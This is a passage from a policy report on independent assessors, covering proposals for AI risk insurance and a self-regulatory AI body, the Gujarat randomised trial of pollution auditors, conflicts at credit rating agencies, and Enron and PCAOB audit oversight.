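- **Catastrophe bonds.** Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose bonds whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry.
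- **A government backstop.** The state would share losses above a certain size, as it does for terrorism in the United States. Victims would be more likely to get compensation, but developers would have less reason to be careful unless they paid a fair price for the protection.
- **Damages for near misses.** A court could make a developer pay for the disaster it almost caused. This would punish recklessness while the company still existed, though only if there was a near miss and somebody found out about it.

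*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate that risk in a survey. To encourage honesty, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and to predict other people's, then rewards answers that are more common than predicted.

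An annual fee based on experts' risk estimates deals with the insolvency problem better than ordinary insurance because developers pay before anything goes wrong. A developer facing a fee of $5 billion a year would have good reason to buy a $100 million safeguard that reduced it. But the fee would be only as accurate as the estimates, and experts can sincerely agree on a number that is wrong. The government would also still need outside assessors to check that a safeguard worked before it reduced the fee.

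### A FINRA for AI

Some developers and legislators prefer a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can expel them. An AI version might set testing standards, accredit evaluators and withdraw a model's certificate.

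An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that this arrangement tends not to stay private. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman wanted exchanges to take the lead in regulating themselves while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules.

The Constitution also generally bars Congress from giving a private body coercive power over companies without government oversight, though courts have allowed private bodies to help when public officials keep the final say. In a preliminary ruling in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion effectively ends a brokerage's business, and a ban on releasing a model could do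 similar damage to an AI developer. Government review makes such decisions more likely to be lawful but also slower, and speed was one of the main reasons for using a private body.

Cato suggests several smaller bodies, each under an agency that already has expertise in the relevant field. One for hacking risks could answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks could answer to the health department. Private experts would design and run tests, while officials would make or promptly review any decision to fine a developer or stop a release. The arrangement seems sensible, but a model that can help with both hacking and biology would have several overseers, and a danger that fits neither field could be missed by all of them.

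The FRONTIER Act makes a similar division. Its verifiers report to the Secretary of Commerce, and only the Secretary can suspend a model. Compulsory insurance could raise the constitutional question less obviously, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not lawfully operate.

An AI FINRA would also depend on a few large members. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so losing the support of one hardly matters. A body with six large members would need money, technical knowledge and cooperation from each of them, and all six would have an interest in keeping its rules mild.

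## A randomised trial of auditor independence in Gujarat

In 2009, four economists and the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began testing whether auditors report more honestly when their clients neither choose nor pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that they do, and that factories then pollute less. This is the most direct evidence available on the client-pays model, because the researchers chose at random which factories would keep choosing and paying their own auditors.

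### Auditors hired by the factories

In 1995, farmers took the state to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which helped fund the trial. The Gujarat High Court then ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to get an outside audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. The auditor spent about a day at the factory in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

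The scheme required auditors to have technical qualifications and to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. On paper, these safeguards are stricter than those in the Illinois Act.

Even so, factories, auditors and the Board all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory, with three visits and laboratory analysis, cost about $800, but factories reported paying $480 on average, and some auditors would supply a report for $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the readings they reported. The Board gave the reports only a cursory look. Industry went to court and lost when it tried to get the audits abolished because the Board was not following them up.

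### How the trial worked

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized factories, mostly textile mills, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them to follow new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
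2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900, whatever it reported. The money came from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically 10 days after the auditor. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the colleges would repeat.
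4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the back-checks got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter got $800 and the least accurate quarter got $700, which kept the average at $900.

The colleges audited only the state's most polluting factories, which belonged to a separate category, so the colleges did not compete with the auditors they checked.

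Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories that were still under the old rules, to see what auditors did when they did not expect to be checked. The auditors had no warning, and the researchers did not pass the results to the Board. In 2011, about six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at 408 of the factories to see whether the factories themselves had changed.

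### Readings just below the legal limit

The pattern was clearest for particulates, the fine soot and dust from a factory's boiler chimney. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 73% of factories had readings between 75% and 100% of that limit, while back-checks found only 19% in the same range. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but back-checks found that 59% did.

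The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-checks did not. The cluster alone would not prove that anyone cheated, because factories might spend just enough on filters to stay legal, or a friendly government might have set the limit where most factories already were. In either case, though, the back-checks would have clustered in the same place. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Auditors gained nothing by making a clean factory look worse, so they probably wrote down a number just inside the limit because it was cheaper than measuring.

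The researchers then compared audits with back-checks for eight air and water pollutants together. These are approximate shares of all readings:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (false passes) | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors passed roughly two-thirds of the readings that were really over the limit. Under the new rules, they passed about one in seven, so false passes fell by about 80%. These figures count readings rather than factories, and a typical factory had about seven readings.

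About 30% of factories filed no audit report in a given year, which could distort the comparison if the missing factories differed between the two groups. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of factories that failed to file, the improvement shrank from 23 percentage points to 19. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while back-checks found 14% in that range.

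Some audit firms (15 of 34 in the second year) worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old. This suggests that the new rules did not work just by attracting more honest auditors. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had a financial incentive.

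### Less pollution from the worst factories

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at factories under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and using it lets researchers average pollutants measured in different units. For example, biochemical oxygen demand measures how much oxygen waste water will use up in a river. Its standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at factories whose waste water got no further treatment, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. That is more than the legal limit of 30, but the average factory was at 191 and would still have been far over the limit. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, gives the overall reduction as 28%.

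Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the trial found no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories.

The way the Board responded to violations probably explains this. Fewer than 10% of its responses were severe, meaning a warning of closure or an order to disconnect the factory's power, when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Owners of factories slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, unlike owners of factories far over it.

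The evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence on false passes. It comes from only about half the factories, because the others were also getting extra inspections in a separate experiment. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, so the true effect could be tiny or twice the estimate. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules also strongly affected the average, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The researchers prefer to leave these readings in because the factories had long records of violations and other samples from them were also bad. That is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the fall quite uncertain.

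The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive", partly because they counted the cost of new pollution equipment but not the cost of running it.

### Four changes in one package

Every factory under the new rules got the whole package, so the trial cannot separate the effects of its parts. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part alone, and they doubt that some would have worked alone. If the Board assigned auditors at random but left fees at $480, auditors could not afford to do the work. If it raised the fee without back-checks, auditors could keep the extra money and still fabricate the numbers. If it added back-checks without random assignment, factories could still look for a lenient auditor. In terms of the invented $5 million example, the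 package removed an honest auditor's risk of losing fees and raised the chance that a dishonest one would be exposed.

The trial offers some evidence on the separate parts of the reform. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules had been falling season by season, as one would expect if they were cleaning up. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, and no such jump occurred under the old rules. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, though the trial had no comparison group that got everything except the bonus.

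After the colleges back-checked an auditor's work at a factory under the old rules, where the auditor had expected no checks, its reports from other factories under those rules became more accurate. The researchers regard this evidence as tentative, but it suggests that fear of exposure has some effect even when the factory pays the auditor.

Higher pay alone does not seem to explain the change. The new fee was about $420 above the old average, but visiting the factories and analysing the samples properly cost about $520 more than auditors had apparently been spending. An average auditor would have made more money by taking the new fee and continuing to invent readings, so something else must have discouraged false reporting.

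### Conditions that favoured the reform

Pollution is unusually easy to back-check because a second team can measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the readings. Judgements, such as whether a company's accounts are fair or whether a risk is acceptable, are much harder to back-check because two honest experts may disagree.

The old system was also about as bad as an audit system can be, with auditors inventing readings. They did so knowingly and could stop when it no longer paid, so the trial gives less guidance about auditors who do the work but unconsciously give a familiar client the benefit of the doubt.

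Random assignment was easy because auditors were plentiful and each audit took only about three days on site. Forty-two firms worked in the first year, and more volunteered than the trial could use. The researchers suggest longer assignments in fields such as company auditing, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. They also warn that their results cover only two years. Over a longer period, auditors might find ways to collude with the people who check them.

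Finally, honest reports went to a regulator that could shut a factory down. Without such a regulator, more truthful audits might have changed nothing at the factories. In the year before the trial, the Board cut off the water or power of about 10% of these factories at least once. The supplement to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) traces one case from the Board's files. The Board inspected a factory in September 2008 and ordered it to close the following January. The factory installed new equipment 16 days later. The Board apparently found this inadequate and ordered the factory to close again in May. It lifted the order in June, after the factory had changed its production process.

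### When random choice did not help

The same economists ran a second experiment alongside the first, on the Board's own inspections, and reported it in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The experiment covered 960 factories, including the 473 in the audit trial. The economists doubled the inspection rate at half of the 960 and required the Board to assign the extra inspections at random.

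The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. The officials who decided on punishments did not know which factories were in the experiment, so the small effect was not due to their taking the extra inspections less seriously. The researchers also sent factories a letter reminding them of the pollution limits, which had no significant effect.

The likely reason is that the Board was already fairly good at choosing which factories to inspect. Half the factories got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could get ten. Random inspections found fewer of the extreme violators that the Board was most willing to punish. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the Board chose led to three times as much pollution control as a random one. This estimate comes from simulations with a model they fitted to the experiment, so it depends on the model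 being roughly right.

The two experiments' findings on random choice are compatible because they took the choice away from different people. The audit trial took it from factories, which wanted lenient auditors. The inspection experiment took it from officials who wanted to find violators and had some idea where they were. This makes a good case for drawing assessors by lot while letting a regulator decide which companies need the closest attention.

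That case depends on the regulator being reasonably honest and well informed. The researchers found that the Board still had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Truthful audits could provide some of that information, which is another reason to fix the audits before adding more inspections.

### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but a court order had created the audit scheme, and the court did not approve the changes until 2015. That year the Board began assigning auditors at random and setting their fees in advance. According to J-PAL, it does this across the state with software that prevents both auditors and officials from influencing who audits which factory. Factories now pay the fixed cost of the audit, which research money covered during the trial.

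The Board had also approved back-checks by academic auditors, but by 2019 it had not introduced them. Officials read the audit reports instead, which can catch a careless report but is unlikely to catch a plausible invented number. A former official told 3ie that the Board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. Nobody gave a specific reason, but 3ie suggests that the Board may have lacked money and staff, or that existing auditors may have used their influence.

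Gujarat therefore adopted a version of the reform that the trial had not tested, in which auditors can still save money by skipping the measurements.

*Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined audit reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. Some of the air readings did not match those from the state pollution control board's own inspections or from continuous chimney monitors. Only six reports estimated the total quantity of pollution a site released, and five of those got it wrong. The reports were not public. The CAG concluded that these failings defeated "the very purpose" of the audit scheme.

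This evidence is much rougher than the trial's. The units included refineries and power stations, which are very different from small textile mills. CAG does not give the size or direction of the mismatches, and readings from different days can differ without any misreporting. It would take another round of hidden back-checks to find out how many false passes remain.

The Board has also become weaker. Between 2008 and 2020, the number of pollution permits it had granted under the main laws more than tripled, from 9,251 to 30,964, but the number of samples it analysed each year rose by only a quarter. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the Board's 728 posts. With so few staff, it will struggle to check its auditors or act on their findings.

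Random assignment itself has lasted longer, and the Board was still using it in April 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020). Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's model but did not adopt it. Neither had a system of outside auditors to reform, and in 2019 their factories were still certifying their own compliance.

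The national government went further in August 2025, when it issued rules to create a profession of registered environmental auditors. These auditors will sample emissions and waste, report violations and, when an authority asks, calculate what a polluter should pay, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. A TaxTMI summary reports that the rules assign auditors at random, prohibit conflicts of interest and set up an agency that can monitor, suspend or debar auditors. How well the rules work will depend largely on whether that agency goes back to the factories to check the auditors' readings. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

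## Credit raters and company auditors paid by those they judge

Gujarat's reform took the choice of auditor away from the factories, but in finance the client has mostly kept it. Borrowers choose and pay the agencies that rate their debts, and companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. Both professions have failed disastrously under this arrangement. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved misleading accounts, and in 2007 and 2008 rating agencies had to downgrade thousands of mortgage securities they had given their top grade. After Enron, Congress created a public body that re-examines auditors' files, but it never created an equivalent for credit ratings.

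### What a credit rating is

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades debts from AAA, the safest, down to D, which means the borrower has defaulted. Moody's and Fitch, its two main competitors, use similar scales. All three separate "investment grade" debt, rated BBB− or better on S&P's scale, from riskier "junk".

John Moody published the first such grades in 1909, in a book about railroad bonds. No regulation relied on them, and anyone could have worked most of them out from public information. Even so, investors evidently valued them. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt found in *The Value of Ratings* (2023) that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, the price fell.

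Regulators later built ratings into their rules. In 1936 they barred American banks from buying bonds rated below investment grade. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to use ratings from agencies it recognised to decide how much capital brokers had to hold. Rules for insurers and money market funds came to rely on ratings too, and many investment funds set similar limits for themselves. Bernstein and colleagues point out that under such rules a rating can change demand for a bond even if the rating contains no information.

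Borrowers therefore want a high rating whether or not anyone believes it. Some investors do too, because a fund allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds can earn more interest if an agency rates a risky bond investment-grade.

### When S&P began to charge issuers

Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds, and S&P did the same in 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers let subscribers pass ratings on to people who had not paid.

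*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the four years when only Moody's charged issuers as a natural experiment. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers too. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the change. Afterwards they rose, and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances would not explain why S&P caught up, because it should have raised both agencies' ratings.

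Jiang and colleagues found the increase in ratings only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker. If S&P had simply adopted a more generous method in 1974, ratings would probably have risen more widely.

This is good evidence that who pays for a rating affects it. It is weaker evidence that ratings got worse, because a comparison with Moody's cannot show which agency was right. S&P may have been too strict when investors paid. That could only be tested against later default records, which is difficult because corporate defaults were rare in the 1970s.

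### Competition from Fitch

Moody's and S&P dominated credit rating for decades, and legislators wanted more competition. Competition increased when Fitch grew into a serious third agency around 2000. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used Fitch's share of ratings in different industries and years to study how its growth affected the other two agencies.

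Becker and Milbourn found that as Fitch's market share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, which matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less accurately. Higher ratings alone could mean that borrowers had become safer, but higher and less accurate ratings are what one would expect if issuers could threaten to take their business to Fitch.

However, Fitch may have gained the most market share in industries that already differed in other ways. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) accounted for lasting differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. The evidence on ordinary corporate bonds is therefore mixed and only partly supports Weil's prediction that licensed AI verifiers would compete by being lenient. The evidence on mortgage securities is much clearer.

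### How mortgage securities got top ratings

In the early 2000s banks bought thousands of home loans at a time and sold investors claims on the repayments, divided into layers called tranches. If homeowners stopped paying, the bottom tranche took the first losses, and the top tranche lost nothing until the ones below it were wiped out. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) applied the same technique to a pool of bonds and other debts, often including the riskier tranches of mortgage securities.

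Suppose a CDO holds $1 billion of debt and its AAA tranche is $700 million. The pool must lose more than $300 million before the AAA investors lose anything. If the rating agency lets the AAA tranche grow to $800 million, those investors are protected against only the first $200 million of losses. The bank that arranged the deal gains because AAA investors accept lower interest, so an agency could do the bank a valuable favour by approving a slightly larger AAA tranche.

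Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, looked for favours to issuers in 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the size of the AAA tranche that a leading agency's own model supported with the size the agency approved. In an earlier draft, they reported that the approved tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model supported.

Experts should sometimes overrule a model, but the pattern of these adjustments suggests that they did not reflect good judgement. The agency added most to the AAA tranches of the CDOs for which its model had allowed the smallest ones, and CDOs with larger additions later suffered more severe downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA.

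Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, also compared two departments within a rating agency. One rated new CDOs, which brought in business, and the other monitored them afterwards. The rating department made more optimistic assumptions than the monitoring department about the same securities, and the CDOs with the most optimistic assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. It is hard to blame the whole failure on ignorance, because the agency's own monitoring department had better estimates.

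Banks could also ask several agencies for a provisional opinion and hire only the most generous, which is known as rating shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz give some evidence of this in *The Credit Rating Crisis*. A tranche with a single rating, especially one from S&P, ran a higher risk of a downgrade in the period up to January 2008.

Rating agencies also seem to have adjusted their ratings to match each other's. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. The agencies disagreed considerably about how likely the underlying debts were to default together, yet they typically approved AAA tranches of identical size. The two studies used different samples and measured different outcomes, so both shopping and matching may have been common. Matching is worse for investors, because a second rating gives them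 no protection if it copies the first.

### The downgrades

Agencies began downgrading these complex securities in mid-2007 and made more than 2,000 downgrades in November alone. Five hundred tranches fell by more than ten notches, enough to take a bond from AAA into junk. *The Credit Rating Crisis* counts more than 11,000 downgrades of securities that had started at AAA. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated for Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006.

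Paying the agencies differently would not have prevented all of this. Their models used data from years when house prices rose fairly steadily, and lenders passed on false information about borrowers' incomes. Many investors with no conflict of interest were also wrong about housing. An agency without that conflict would probably still have made large mistakes, though it would have had less reason to override its own model in the banks' favour.

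### Would a lenient agency lose its reputation?

Defenders of issuer-paid ratings usually argue that an agency depends on its reputation, since issuers have no reason to pay for S&P's opinion if investors stop believing it. S&P also has thousands of clients, so it can afford to lose one. In terms of the earlier worked example, the cost of exposure is huge and the fees from any single client are small.

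The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, concludes in *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) that issuer-paid ratings give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the potential conflict of interest. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs in the crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

That shows the agencies put the securities in roughly the right order, but not that the grades meant what investors thought they meant. If 10% of AAA securities defaulted and 40% of BBB ones did, the order would be correct, but a pension fund that had expected well under 1% of its AAA holdings to default would be in serious trouble. Regulations also depend on each grade's level of risk, not just the order, because they set how much capital a bank must hold against an AAA security.

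Reputation is probably a better check on raters of ordinary corporate bonds than on raters of mortgage securities. Corporate bonds have many issuers, and investors can compare decades of ratings with actual defaults. A handful of banks arranged a large share of mortgage deals. A bank that planned fifty more could threaten to take them all to another rater, and investors would not find out for years whether the ratings were accurate.

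Even corporate ratings show signs of favouritism. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less often. Investors partly allowed for this by paying less for those firms' bonds. This reduced the harm but did not stop the practice, and it does not protect a fund whose rules are based only on the rating.

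The crisis was a fairly hard test of the reputation argument. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle American government claims about its pre-crisis ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million. Both companies survived comfortably, and together with Fitch they still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings by agencies registered in the United States. Investors could hardly abandon all three, particularly while rules and contracts required a rating from one of them.

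### The public board that never opened

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board, with investors in the majority, to assign an agency to produce the first rating of each new structured product. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought others from agencies of its choice, but an agency would no longer have won the first job by being lenient.

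Opponents worried that investors would mistake an assignment for a government endorsement, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. The second objection depends on how the board chose agencies. Under a lottery, a bad agency would be as likely to get work as a good one. A board that tracked the agencies' records could send more work to the accurate ones, but it would have to wait years for defaults to show which ones were accurate.

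The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea and then adopt the Senate's version unless it found a better one. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never set up the board, but it did adopt other rules, including one in 2014 that keeps an agency's sales staff out of its rating decisions. This separation seems sensible, but the analysts still know who pays their employer.

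Nobody therefore knows how the board would have worked. The closest experiment is the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat, but a credit rating takes far longer to check than a pollution reading.

### Ratings that investors pay for

Having investors pay for ratings again would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but not all of them. Egan-Jones, a small American agency, built its business on subscriptions from investors. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that it tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Investors want to buy these bonds when a better rating would let them hold less capital. Fazeli's explanation is that rules based on ratings encourage inflated ratings, whoever pays for them.

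An investor-paid agency can still act as a check on issuer-paid ones. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them, and found that they became more responsive to credit risk afterwards. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so something else about those companies could account for part of the change. But an agency plausibly takes more care when a rival publishes ratings that the rated company did not pay for.

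It would be hard to fund the whole industry through subscriptions alone. Subscribers can still share a rating as soon as they receive it, now electronically rather than by photocopy. Investors would also have to pay for ratings of small, obscure borrowers whose debt few of them intend to buy.

### What Enron paid Arthur Andersen

Company auditors check whether accounts give a fair picture of a business. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million.

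Documents that congressional investigators later released show that Andersen considered Enron's fees when deciding whether to keep it as a client. Senior partners met in February 2001 to discuss the decision. They knew that Enron's accounting was aggressive, and a note of the meeting also recorded that its fees could plausibly reach $100 million a year. They decided to keep Enron as a client. In March, Andersen took Carl Bass, one of its accounting experts, off Enron's work after Enron complained about him. Bass had objected to several of the company's transactions.

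Enron was a very large client, but it supplied well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide income of around $9 billion a year, far below the usual 10% or 15% threshold for one client's share of fees. The pressure fell on the Houston office and on the partner in charge there, whose career depended heavily on Enron. Any limit on fees for AI assessors would miss this kind of dependence if it looked only at the whole organisation.

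Andersen's collapse also shows that the risk to a firm's reputation does not always restrain its auditors, even when exposure would destroy the firm. After Andersen destroyed Enron documents, prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice, and its clients left within months. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. The partners presumably thought exposure unlikely or did not think they were doing anything wrong. The collapse also reduced the five big accounting firms to four, so a government would now hesitate to destroy another.

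### The reforms of 2002

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It bans auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, including designing financial computer systems and running internal audits. They can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The independent directors on that committee, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, now hire and pay the auditor. The audit firm must replace its lead partner on the audit after five years, but it can keep the client indefinitely.

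These rules weaken the incentive to please a paying client but don't remove it. The consulting ban would have cut much of the $27 million that Enron paid its auditor for non-audit work, but the auditor would still have received $25 million in audit fees.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers auditors, sets their standards, inspects their work and can punish them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Public companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees. Public companies' share of its $362.1 million budget for 2026 is $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. Some people want a similar common fund for AI, but this one pays only the people who check the auditors, and companies still pay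 their own auditors.

PCAOB inspectors choose some audits at random and most because they look risky. They read the auditor's files and question its staff. The most serious finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Inspectors do not usually recount the client's stock, so their check is less complete than Gujarat's repeat measurements and could miss a convincing forgery that the auditor had accepted.

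### Whether inspection improves audits

The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, says inspections have "contributed meaningfully to improving audit quality over time". He has an interest in saying so, but independent evidence also supports the claim, some of it from countries that barred the board's inspectors.

Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB. For years some governments, including China's, refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Auditors subject to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported weaknesses in a client's financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Before inspections began, the two groups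 showed no visible difference in quality, which makes it more likely that inspection caused the later difference.

The prospect of inspection also drove some bad auditors out of the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing public companies after the Act. Those that left were generally of lower quality, and their former clients got better audits from the firms that replaced them. These effects cannot all be attributed to inspections, because the Act changed many things at once.

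Auditors therefore seem to do better work when someone may check their work again, even if the client still pays them, as the back-checks in Gujarat also suggested.

### The latest results

In 2025 the PCAOB reviewed parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. These are the shares with a Part I.A deficiency, according to Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*.

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
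|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected less often | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

A deficiency does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, emphasises this in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) and notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed at the six largest firms led to a company correcting its accounts. This is only partly reassuring, because an auditor that skipped the work is in a poor position to know whether the accounts needed correcting. The deficiency rates also overstate how common bad audits are if inspectors are good at choosing risky audits to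 inspect.

George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, questions the size of the improvement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). If the Big Four had kept improving at their earlier pace, their rate would have been between 14% and 17%, not 8%. He puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. EY improved most, from 28% to 5%.

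The reports are published only after a private process. Each firm sees a draft and has 30 days to ask the board to change it. Once the board has approved the report, the firm can ask the SEC to review it. In 2025 all four reports had the same date, but in 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last. Kramer thinks the most likely reason is that some firms persuaded the board to drop findings, though he admits that this is speculation based on other speculation.

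There are other explanations. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB might also have picked less risky audits than in 2024, and Kramer's odds don't rule that out because they cover only random variation. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), the Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 before it rose to 26% in 2022, so 8% is somewhat less strange than it looks beside the last few years.

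The table gives some evidence against special treatment for the Big Four, since rates also fell sharply at smaller American firms with much less political influence. The lower rates are equally consistent with a real improvement across the profession and with more lenient inspectors. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators abroad saw more problems in their 2025 survey. In October 2026 Logothetis said the PCAOB was still trying to identify what had produced its results.

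Inspection results have a general weakness as a measure of an industry. A fall in the rate of deficiencies can mean that audits improved or that inspectors became more lenient, and outsiders who cannot see the files have little way to tell which.

### Why ratings have no equivalent

The SEC has examined every recognised rating agency annually since the Dodd-Frank Act, but a 2006 law bars it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. SEC staff can find that an agency broke its own procedures or let a salesperson influence an analyst. They cannot change an AAA rating to BBB, even if they think the analyst was too optimistic. The PCAOB, by contrast, can find that a particular audit lacked the evidence to support its conclusion.

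The restriction has a respectable purpose, since a government that could overrule ratings might use that power to protect its own debts or those of a favoured bank. Ratings are also forecasts, so honest analysts can disagree about them, whereas an inspector can usually establish whether an auditor tested an invoice. Even so, an inspector could have asked why an agency had approved a larger AAA tranche than its model supported, and checked its file for a good reason, without having to forecast house prices.

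### The PCAOB under pressure

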